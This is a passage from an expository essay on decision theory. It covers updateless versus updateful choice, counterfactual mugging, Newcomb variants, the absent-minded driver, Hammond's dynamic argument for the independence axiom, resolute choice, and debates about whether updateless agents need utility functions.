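The gardener could reach this answer without revising her beliefs. Her prior probability of a warning followed by frost is 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.3. Leaving the plants uncovered after a warning therefore contributes −0.3 · 100 = −$30 to a policy's value, and covering them contributes −0.4 · 20 = −$8. Dividing both numbers by 0.4 gives the −$75 and −$20 in the table. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which is larger, so after a warning an updateless gardener and an updateful one both cover the plants.

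The best policy and the best actions can coincide even when an agent acts more than once and her earlier actions affect what she observes later, as long as her policy doesn't influence those observations in any other way. She can start with the last choice, find the best action for every possible history, and work back to the first. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, explains that this procedure, backward induction, relies on dynamic consistency. An expected utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if she updates by conditioning and her attitude to risk stays the same.

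### Conditioning as the best plan

The derivation uses P(s | o) as the agent's belief after observing o. A well-known argument for updating in this way treats an updating plan as a policy that assigns a set of beliefs to each observation. Savage gave an early version of the argument, and Brown gave a later one in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976). Suppose the gardener will face a decision after the forecast and will maximise expected utility using whatever beliefs she then has. No updating plan has higher expected utility under her prior than conditioning, because conditional probabilities lead her to the action that makes each term of the sum largest.

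Any other plan does worse in at least some decisions. Suppose she plans to assign frost a probability of only 50% after a warning. She will still cover her plants for $20, so the error costs her nothing. But if covering them cost $60, she would leave them uncovered, expecting to lose $50. Under her prior, the expected loss after a warning is $75, which is $15 more than the cost of covering them. The error would therefore cost her $15 after a warning, or 0.4 · 15 = $6 on average.

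In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) give a version that involves no practical decision. They assign utility to the beliefs themselves, depending on the state of the world, and prove that under certain conditions conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The main condition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*, is strong propriety, which means that every probability function has a better expected score than any other when the expectation is calculated with that function. A squared-error penalty meets this condition. If the probability after a warning is 75%, a belief of 75% has an expected penalty of 0.75 · 0.25² + 0.25 · 0.75² = 0.1875, while a belief of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25.

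These arguments are about which updating plan is best before the evidence arrives. They show that an agent should plan to condition. To conclude that she should actually condition once the evidence arrives, we also need the principle that a rational agent carries out the plan she judged best. The updateless agent applies the same principle to actions when it pays Omega. So someone who defends conditioning this way but refuses to pay has to explain why the principle applies to beliefs and not to actions.

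The arguments also rely on the three conditions. In counterfactual mugging, conditioning on tails leads the agent to refuse to pay, and before the toss she can foresee that this will lose her the prize on heads. By her prior, she would do better if she planned to keep treating heads and tails as equally likely even after learning the result, provided she will also take into account how her answer affects Omega's prediction.

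### When the world responds to the policy

Counterfactual mugging violates the condition on payoffs. A policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = 1/2 · u(heads, π(tails)) + 1/2 · u(tails, π(tails))

The response to tails appears in both terms. An agent who chooses after the toss maximises only the term for tails, although the same choice determines the much larger term for heads.

A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can violate the condition on observations instead. The agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

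| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Probability that it is full | Expected value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |

Once the agent sees what is in the boxes, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so an agent who chooses at that point will take both whether or not the box is full. This is worth $11,000 ex ante. The best policy is worth $979,010 more because it makes a full box far more likely. If the predictor filled the box by tossing a coin, the policy would not affect what the agent saw, and taking both would be best whether the agent chose a policy in advance or an action after looking.

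Which conditions fail depends partly on how we describe the problem. In counterfactual mugging, if we treat being offered the $10,000 as an observation, its probability is 1/2 if the policy is to pay and 0 if it is to refuse, so the condition on observations also fails. Under either description, we can't choose each response separately.

### The absent-minded driver

The condition on memory can fail even if nobody predicts anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, worth 4, the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both means a night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. A LessWrong post, *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, compares this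 with Newcomb's problem and points out that the driver's two decisions are linked only by his poor memory.

The driver's policy can only specify a probability p of continuing whenever he sees an intersection. Its expected value is

p² · 1 + p(1 − p) · 4 = 4p − 3p²

Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

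Now suppose he follows this policy and reaches an intersection. Over many such journeys he would reach the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so it seems reasonable to think that he is at the first with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he chooses a new p for the rest of the journey, its expected value is

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (p + 4(1 − p))

This is highest when p = 1/3, so he wants to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an intersection. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 ex ante.

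The agreement result doesn't apply because the driver can observe "I am at an intersection" twice in a single journey. The same choice then applies twice, which produces the p², and we cannot break the policy's value into separate terms. Piccione and Rubinstein also point out that "being at the second intersection" cannot be one of Savage's states, since it depends on what the driver did at the first. They define perfect recall as being able to reconstruct, at each decision, everything one has observed and done. For agents with perfect recall, a policy is best ex ante exactly when the agent would never want to revise it later.

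In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, one of many replies to the paper, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) concluded that "there is no paradox or inconsistency". They argued that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Exiting now is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6. Continuing is also worth 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

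He has no reason to keep to it either, since any other probability of continuing now looks just as good. A policy that isn't the best can also pass this test. Suppose someone has to choose between a left and a right button twice, and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets $2 for pressing right both times, $1 for pressing left both times and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press left on the other occasion, pressing left is better each time, although pressing right twice would pay more.

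Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that most of the responses recover the original plan of exiting with probability 1/3, but using different assumptions about what the driver controls. They are not convinced that he should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he may soon face an identical situation. If he instead assumes that any policy he picks now will also govern his later choice, the only stable policy is again to exit with probability 5/9.

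Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach another answer by assigning probabilities to combinations of a final destination and a time. They conclude that the driver should continue with probability about 0.53 when he sees an intersection. They argue that only this policy protects him from a series of bets that is certain to lose him money. But its expected payoff at the planning stage is about 1.28, slightly less than the original plan's.

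Some forgetting is deliberate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of testing an AI agent in a simulation, which is informative only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from real use. The agent must therefore also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. They also describe a medical system that deletes what it learned about unsuitable blood donors. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI systems and teams judge each action by its effect on ex ante utility. One advantage is that the agent doesn't need beliefs about situations its policy never reaches.

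Finding the best policy for such agents is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems widely thought to have none. Tewolde and Zhang's team found that a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny examples. They therefore look for policies that a causal agent would not want to change at any single point, assuming it keeps to the policy everywhere else. At such a policy, the ex ante utility function does not slope upward in any available direction, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. The driver's ex ante utility is 4p − 3p², which has zero slope at p = 2/3.

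*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares this causal test with an evidential one, in which the agent assumes it will make the same choice every time it faces the same situation. The two tests use different beliefs about where the agent is. The causal test uses "thirding", which counts every visit to an intersection and gives the 3/5 above. The evidential test uses a form of "halving", which keeps the prior probability of each whole journey and divides it among the visits on that journey. Under the evidential test with halving, the driver's calculation at an intersection is the same as the one he made in the bar.

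### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

The driver's problem suggests a way to make a causal agent's actions match the best policy when there is a predictor. If the predictor simulates the agent, she may, like the driver, make the same choice twice without knowing which occasion she is on. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate to what extent this approach works.

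In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Even on a causal calculation, taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 · 1,000,000 − 0.5 · 1,000 = $499,500.

We can model a less accurate predictor as one that only sometimes runs a simulation. For example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, simulate the agent if it lands tails, and fill the box at random if it lands heads. An agent who reasons as a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, and she should still take one box.

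Cooper and colleagues generalise this to problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough, there are beliefs about her location under which the best policy ex ante is also acceptable to a causal agent. As with the driver, it may not be the only acceptable policy. The method can fail where the dependence jumps suddenly, as with the predictor that fills the box only for agents who are certain to take just one box.

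The agent must also take seriously the possibility that she is inside the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything that is certain to act as she does. This belief would make a causal agent follow the best policy, but someone who doubts that she should follow that policy could reasonably doubt the belief too.

### One causal extension and two evidential ones

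Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential theory to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. To predict its next observation, the agent still needs a probability for the hidden state s. If h is the history so far, a is the next action and π is the policy from now on, there are three natural choices:

- Action-evidential theory uses P(s | h, a), which treats the next action as evidence.
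- Policy-evidential theory uses P(s | h, π), which treats everything the agent would do from now on as evidence.
- Causal theory uses P(s | h), which treats neither as evidence.

Policy-evidential and action-evidential decision theory can disagree. Everitt and colleagues extend their story about the parasite that makes people fond of cats by letting the agent pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Later the agent may come across a kitten. A policy-evidential agent reasons from the start that it would not stroke the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't pay the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

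Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory makes the same predictions whether the agent intervenes on its whole future policy or only on its next action. Intervening on an action cuts the link from the hidden state to that action, so the action carries no information about the state. Later actions also come too late to cause the next observation. In the proof, the probabilities of the later observations sum to one and drop out of the formula, leaving only the effect of the next action.

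A causal agent's best policy still doesn't always consist of its best actions. The result covers only interventions on what the agent does from now on, which don't change the hidden state, including whatever a predictor has already learned from it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a causal agent would pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, because it foresees that it will otherwise take both.

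Policy-evidential theory is also not updateless, because it evaluates policies only from the current history onwards and accepts only those whose every action is best when it is taken. In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they would take both boxes if they knew the contents. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both anyway. Everitt and colleagues consider it best to be indifferent to looking and take one box regardless, but none of the three agents does this.

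### Should a theory require agreement?

The LessWrong writer who wanted the rankings of actions and policies to agree gave a formula for each:

EU(a; x) = Σ P(a ↪ z; x) · U(z)

EU(π; x) = Σ P(π ↪ z; x) · U(z)

The supposition functions P(a ↪ z; x) and P(π ↪ z; x) give the probability of outcome z under action a or policy π, given information x. The proposal was that both formulas must lead to the same actions. The writer did not expect this to fully determine the two functions, but hoped it would narrow the search to theories under which an agent can coordinate with itself at different times.

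In problems that meet the three conditions, the requirement adds nothing, because the formulas already agree. In other problems, its effect depends on the information x. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that evaluates both the action and the policy after seeing tails can conclude both times that paying loses $100, so there is no disagreement for the requirement to rule out. Such a disagreement arises only if the agent evaluates policies using its prior and actions using its later beliefs.

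Read this way, the requirement rules out an agent that, before the toss, judges paying to be the best policy and then refuses to pay. One practical reason to want this is that such an agent would spend money beforehand to bind itself, like the causal agent that buys the $300,000 contract. But causal theorists who think it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it will reject the requirement, because they attribute the disagreement between the best policy and the best action to the situation, not to a fault in their theory.

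Someone who accepts the requirement can meet it in more than one way. We could revise the action formula so that supposing "I pay" also changes what Omega predicted, and so that the formula still counts the heads prize after the coin lands tails. The agent then pays, as its best policy prescribes. Or we could revise the policy formula to hold Omega's prediction fixed while comparing policies, as Savage's formula did when the states included the prediction. Refusing is then better by $50 before the toss and by $100 after it, so the agent plans to refuse and then refuses.

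The agent that pays expects to be richer only if we assume that the prediction varies with the policy, and the other agent's policy formula holds the prediction fixed. That formula is not always far-fetched. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's DNA at birth, so from any point after birth, a causal agent will judge taking both boxes to be the best policy as well as the best action. To decide which formula should change, we need a separate argument about whether the prediction should vary when we suppose a different policy.

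## Does choosing a whole policy remove the case for the independence axiom?

A representation theorem applies to an agent's preferences among policies only if those preferences obey the theorem's axioms. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that whatever two lotteries have in common not affect which one the agent prefers. The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known argument for it in 1988, deriving it from principles about making several decisions in a row. An updateless agent breaks one of these principles when it pays Omega. Some writers on LessWrong have concluded that such an agent has no reason to obey independence, and others that it has no reason to have a utility function.

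### Hammond's argument

Hammond's argument is about decision trees, which contain points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and final consequences. A behaviour rule says which options are acceptable at each choice point of every tree. The argument has three main premises:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however the trees are shaped.
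- Consistency: in the part of a tree that still lies ahead, the rule recommends what it would recommend if that part were a separate tree.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that we can build from the consequences.

Hammond proved that if an agent satisfies these premises, her ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and obeys independence. If her behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, she maximises expected utility.

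The argument is easiest to follow with the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the usual version, a person chooses first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Nothing | €1 million | €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C, but no utility function fits both choices. The first requires 0.11 · u(€1m) to be greater than 0.10 · u(€5m) + 0.01 · u(€0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

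Each choice can be drawn as a tree that starts with a random draw from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. If the number is 89 or lower, the agent receives a fixed prize. If it is higher, she chooses between €1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of €5 million. In the first tree the fixed prize is €1 million, so her options amount to A and B. In the second tree it is €0, so they amount to C and D.

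Once one of the 11 balls has come up, the rest of the first tree is identical to the rest of the second. By consistency, she must make the same choice in both. By consequentialism, her choice in each tree must match the one she would make if someone offered her the two lotteries directly. She must therefore choose A and C if she takes the sure million, or B and D if she takes the gamble, so she can't choose A and D.

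The same construction works for any lotteries and any chance above zero of reaching the choice point. If that chance could be zero, both options there would give the same overall lottery, so both would be acceptable. By consistency, the agent would then have to be indifferent between everything.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, presents the theory as a way to avoid consequences that people could have known they would regret. He borrows an example from Leonard Savage, who had made the Allais choices and later decided they were a mistake. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio. Buying the radio with the car is a mistake only if its value to him should not depend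 on what else he is buying. Someone who chooses A and D thinks the value of the gamble does depend on what else the lottery contains.

Recent summaries divide the premises differently. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post that started a long debate in 2026, divides them into dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan one made at the start) and "consequentialism" (choosing only on the basis of what can still happen). This "consequentialism" is separability, and it is close to what Hammond calls consistency. Hammond uses "consequentialism" for the premise that makes step-by-step behaviour match a choice made in advance. The conclusion is the same under either division. The post accepts that the argument is valid, but points out that an agent that gives up separability can violate independence and still be dynamically consistent.

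### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose an agent prefers D to C before the draw, but would take the sure million over the gamble if those were the only things on offer. She holds a ticket that pays €1 million if one of the 11 balls comes up, which is lottery C. For €10, a trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for the gamble, which would give her lottery D. If one of the 11 balls then comes up, the trader will offer to reverse the exchange for another €10. What happens depends on how she plans:

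- A naive chooser doesn't take her later change of mind into account. She pays €10 for the gamble and, if one of the 11 balls comes up, €10 to get her old ticket back. Whichever ball comes up, she is worse off than if she had done nothing.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it. She sees that she would reverse the exchange, so she refuses the first offer and keeps C.
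- A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. She pays €10 for the gamble and refuses the second offer, which gives her D, the lottery she wanted.

The naive chooser is a money pump, because the trader can take her money and give her nothing in return. The post originally said that the other two choosers escape this, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected it in the comments. On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if she pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decisions she would face. This can happen to a sophisticated chooser. Suppose she has the ticket for the gamble and knows that someone will offer to exchange it for the sure million if one of the 11 balls comes up. She expects to accept, which would leave her with C, so she pays €10 now to have the offer withdrawn. She could have kept D for free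 by refusing the offer later.

A resolute chooser would refuse a later offer to depart from her plan, so she has no reason to pay to prevent herself from accepting one. Edward McClennen developed this position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It gives up separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. When one of the 11 balls comes up, a resolute chooser with the Allais preferences takes the sure million in the first tree and the gamble in the second, although what can still happen is the same in both.

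It might seem that without independence an agent would have to compare whole plans, since she could not judge each response separately. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, show that she needs less than independence. In their example, an investor will build either a wind farm or a small nuclear reactor after learning which party has won the presidency. She ranks her four plans in this order:

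1. Build the wind farm whoever wins.
2. Build the reactor if the Republican wins and the wind farm if the Democrat wins.
3. Build the reactor whoever wins.
4. Build the wind farm if the Republican wins and the reactor if the Democrat wins.

What she wants to build after a Republican win depends on what she would have built after a Democratic one, so her ranking violates Savage's sure-thing principle. She can still check a plan by asking, for each result, whether she would rather change her response to it and keep the rest of the plan. The best plan always passes this test. Grant and his co-authors prove that the test rules out every plan that is not best if and only if her preferences are decomposable, meaning that if switching from one plan to another would not be an improvement after either result alone, switching after both would not be an improvement either. The investor's preferences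 are decomposable, so the test leads her to the first plan.

A similar test can pass an inferior policy when someone rewards the policy as a whole. Suppose Omega rewards agents that would do the same thing on heads as on tails. Always paying passes the test, because changing either response alone loses the reward. But never paying is better, since it earns the same reward at no cost.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

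Thornley summarises a dilemma for resolute choice from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). When the resolute chooser takes the gamble in the second tree, she may still prefer the sure million, in which case she is acting against her own preferences, which seems irrational. Or she may have changed her preferences to fit the plan, but then she is no longer defending the preferences she started with. Another reader of the post added that an agent who gives up separability picks an option she likes less than another she could have. That is much the same fault people find in agents who fall for money pumps.

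The post's author replies that an agent may have had preferences about whole trajectories all along. The main example is ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. Suppose a repeated bet adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40%, with equal chances. Staking everything raises average wealth by 5% per round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, so nearly everyone who keeps doing it ends up poor. An agent that maximises growth will therefore not stake everything.

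This agent, however, may not violate independence. A commenter pointed out that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth would also refuse to stake everything, and she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The author replied that no single utility function covers every case, because the growth rule becomes linear when gains are added to wealth instead of multiplying it. The commenter was not convinced, since the logarithm is also nearly linear when bets are small compared with wealth.

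The reply to Gustafsson doesn't depend on this example. An agent whose preferences are about whole plans neither acts against them nor changes them when she carries out the best plan. The dilemma remains a serious problem for someone who, after the draw, prefers the sure million. An updateless agent's preferences are about whole plans, because after tails it ranks policies exactly as it did before the toss, with the policy of paying still at the top.

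Resolute and updateless agents differ, though. *the entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a sequel to the 2026 post, explains that resoluteness is about whether an agent keeps to a plan it has already made, while updatelessness is about the point of view from which it chooses a policy. In Nesov's story, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has come up tails. A merely resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out, so it has no reason to pay. An updateless agent works out which policy would have been best to adopt before the toss and follows it, so it pays.

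### Caring about worlds that did not happen

In a 2022 comment that the post quotes, the researcher Scott Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake. He wrote that every argument for it that he knew of assumes that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else. Updateless agents still care about those worlds.

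His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who together count as one agent. They are deciding where to buy a house and live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer next week that would take them both to California. Bob would like California far more than either city, while Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already gets so much of what he wants in the 80% of cases where they go to California.

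The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta, to an 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston. This is a direct violation of independence. One rule that leads to these choices is to maximise the product of the two spouses' expected utilities, which favours options that leave neither of them badly off. Suppose, for illustration, that their utilities are:

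| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Without California, Boston's product is 2 · 2 = 4 and Atlanta's is 3 · 1 = 3, so Boston wins. With an 80% chance of California, a policy of otherwise choosing Atlanta gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2, a product of 18.04. Otherwise choosing Boston gives them 2 and 8.4, a product of 16.8, so Atlanta wins.

A trader might try to exploit them by waiting until the offer has fallen through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. They would refuse, because they still count Bob's good prospects in the worlds where he got the job. Garrabrant adds that they could reason this way even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston beforehand. If the offer fell through overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed on earlier and do that.

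The example does undermine Hammond's argument. The couple's remaining options are Atlanta and Boston, just as if there had never been a job in California, but they choose differently than they would have in that case. Hammond's consistency premise forbids this, but an agent that still cares about the other worlds has no reason to accept it.

"Every argument" is too strong. The complete class theorem compares whole policies from the start, so it doesn't require the agent to forget anything, though it takes numerical payoffs as given. The April 2026 theorem about a leader who picks a successor fits Garrabrant's description better, since its first axiom is a form of separability.

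Updateless agents can also obey independence. Paying Omega does not violate it, since the two policies have different prizes on heads. One reader of the 2026 post argued more generally that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence when we look at its single actions, but can obey it when choosing among policies. The sequel likewise separates how an agent scores a prospect from when it chooses its policy. This answers the original post's claim that updatelessness leads away from independence. It doesn't answer Garrabrant, who says only that rational agents need not have a utility function.

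To answer him, we would need a reason for an agent that chooses whole policies to obey the axiom. Benja Fallenstein offers one in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet gets you $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game. You would bet on heads if you knew Omega was still around, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew it had left. Betting on heads is therefore better in one case and no worse in the other, so you should do it even when you don't know whether Omega has left.

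Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already consider the hypothesis more likely than you do. Likewise, if one result would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the action more attractive than you do.

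The argument is persuasive in the case of the bet, but not in the case of Alice and Bob. They would have preferred Boston if they had always known that there would be no offer, but they will still prefer Atlanta if they learn this next week. Fallenstein's reasoning requires these two preferences to be the same, which again assumes separability. The 2026 post concedes too much when it grants that independence is almost trivially true for an agent that chooses among complete plans, because the couple are also choosing among complete plans and their ranking is definite.

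### How doubts about independence led to updateless theory

In the discussion of the 2026 post, Wei Dai wrote that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. In 2009 he published *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, about an agent that doesn't know where or when it is in the world. He argued that independence makes sense when the uncertainty is about which possible world is actual. Only one of them is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what the agent wants in this one. But when the agent is uncertain about its location, all the locations are real, and what happens at one can matter at another.

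Dai gives an example in which someone copies you in your sleep. You and your copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a working vaccine. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, there is a 50% chance that both of you are protected and a 50% chance that neither is. The same is true if you both press B. But if you both press C, exactly one of you is certain to be protected.

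For you, button C is an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. If you are indifferent between the vaccines, independence requires you to be indifferent between C and either vaccine, but you should clearly prefer C. Expected utility theory can handle the problem if the outcomes describe what happens to both of you. The calculation then doesn't use the probability that you are the original.

Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. When Dai asked what kind of decision theory could deal with this, Nesov answered that an agent should consider whole strategies instead of individual actions, "so that there is only one global decision". Two months later Dai wrote up the first version of updateless decision theory.

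That version still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone found the right method, and wrote in 2026 that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open. Updateless theory therefore started from doubts about independence, and expected utility was adopted provisionally, without a new argument for it.

### An agent that makes only one choice

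Nesov later drew a more radical conclusion from the idea of one global decision, which is that an agent that becomes updateless loses the original reason for having a utility function. On this view, the axioms require the many choices of an updateful agent to cohere with one another. An updateless agent picks one policy, once, from one prior, so it has no other choices for that one to cohere with, and its preferences could take any form.

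Nesov's objection goes further than Garrabrant's. Garrabrant rejects independence but allows an agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Nesov's objection casts doubt on those axioms too, since transitivity, like independence, concerns whether choices between different pairs of options are consistent with each other.

Neither of Alice and Bob's choices violates independence on its own. Suppose we describe them as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight w on Alice's and 1 − w on Bob's. Choosing Boston over Atlanta fits any w below 1/2, while choosing Atlanta if the job in California falls through fits any w above 1/2. An expected utility maximiser could make either choice but not both, so a couple that faces only one of these decisions will never make the pair of choices that violates independence.

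Fallenstein had considered this problem in 2012. A perfect reasoner, she wrote, could work out in advance what to do in every possible situation and record it in a giant table. Its only choice would then be between tables. But we can't foresee exactly which options we will have, so we need general principles. She imagined someone who has a powerful AI and must give it a formula for choosing the best table from whichever set turns out to be available. The formula has to cover many sets of tables, even if the AI will only face one of them.

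Nesov responds that this asks what the agent would do if most of its policies became unavailable just before it chose, which isn't what happens. He is right about an ideal agent that knows all its options and chooses once. But Fallenstein's reply works for anyone who has to settle on preferences before knowing the options, including an agent's designer and any agent with limited foresight. They need a ranking that covers hypothetical choices, and we can ask whether that ranking is transitive. We can also ask whether it obeys independence, but her reply gives no reason why it should. For example, a rule that maximises the product of two expected utilities also covers every set of options, yet it can violate independence.

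Nesov thinks that some form of coherence belongs in any decision theory and may be a reason to want something other than pure updatelessness. He does not conclude that expected utility is simply wrong, and he thinks neither coherence nor updatelessness is complete enough to refute the other.

In 2026 Abram Demski, who also works on updateless theory, suggested where the coherence might come from. He evaluates decision procedures, which can be used in many different problems and several times within a single problem. On his account, an agent is a large number of related decisions that serve a shared purpose, so its decisions should not work against one another. One way to make this precise is to require that no other procedure would be better by the standards of some of its decision points and no worse by the standards of the rest. This gives an updateless agent more than one decision to keep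 coherent. But the requirement rules out only wasteful conflict and is weaker than independence.

### Can fairness be part of the outcome?

Another way to defend independence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Suppose a parent has one old car and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the car, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. This seems to violate independence, which requires her to be indifferent between the coin toss and giving the car to either child. Fallenstein replies that the outcome should include everything the parent cares about. "My younger child got the car after a coin toss" is a different outcome from "I gave the car to my younger child", and the parent may prefer the first.

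Fallenstein also doubts that the parent really wants each child to have a 50% chance. Suppose the parent could let the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher decide by saying which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. Each child would then also have a 50% chance, so if the parent would still rather toss a coin, she values the coin toss and not the probabilities.

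Thornley defends independence against the Allais choices in the same way. Someone who turns down a certain million and gets nothing may be especially disappointed, and getting nothing with that disappointment is a worse outcome than getting nothing without it. Another reader proposed testing this by giving the prize to a charity, so that the person choosing never learns the result. If people still chose A and D, disappointment could not explain their choices. Neither knew of a study that had tried this.

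One reader of Garrabrant's example took the same approach with Alice and Bob, and suggested giving them a utility function that depends on whether the offer came. Atlanta after the California offer didn't come would then be a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job in California. This handles the case Garrabrant describes. But with the utilities in the table above, the couple choose Atlanta only if the chance of California was greater than 1/9. If it was 5%, they choose Boston. So the outcome also has to record how likely the offer was, as in "Atlanta after missing an 80% chance of California".

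At that point independence no longer constrains them. The axiom compares mixtures in which the same outcomes appear with different probabilities. If every outcome includes the probability of what might have happened instead, the same outcome can't appear in a mixture with a different probability. The author complains in a note added to the 2026 post that if outcomes can include any feature of the context, no pattern of behaviour can violate the axiom, so it can't show that anyone is irrational.

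Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) why this is also a problem for arguments like Hammond's. These arguments use decision trees in which the same outcome occurs at several points. If an outcome includes everything an agent cares about, and she cares about how she came to it, such trees may be impossible. Hammond's premise that the rule covers every tree would then require it to cover trees that make no sense.

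Schwarz suggests repairing the argument by considering an agent who cares only about money, as we do in Newcomb's problem, and showing that she would lose money by violating the axioms. If the right decision rule is the same for everyone, whatever they care about, her loss would count against any rule that violates the axioms. This repair makes the outcomes well defined again. But it still works only if the agent loses money, and a resolute or updateless agent who cares only about money can avoid the loss by carrying out her plan.

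The defence works best if we decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the choices. Fallenstein allows agents to care about any feature of the world, but points out that there are many features they don't care about. An agent who says that only money matters to her and still chooses A and D has violated independence, and redescribing the outcomes afterwards doesn't change that. Garrabrant's couple say they care about what would have happened in other worlds. Including this in the description of their outcomes is accurate, but it gives them no reason to change their choices.

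Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) aims for fairness while keeping expected utility. Suppose an AI will soon learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, and both are equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. If each possible set of values counts only what happens in the world where humans hold those values, the best policy is to find out what humans value and fill the world with it. This policy has an expected value of 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 90 = 95.

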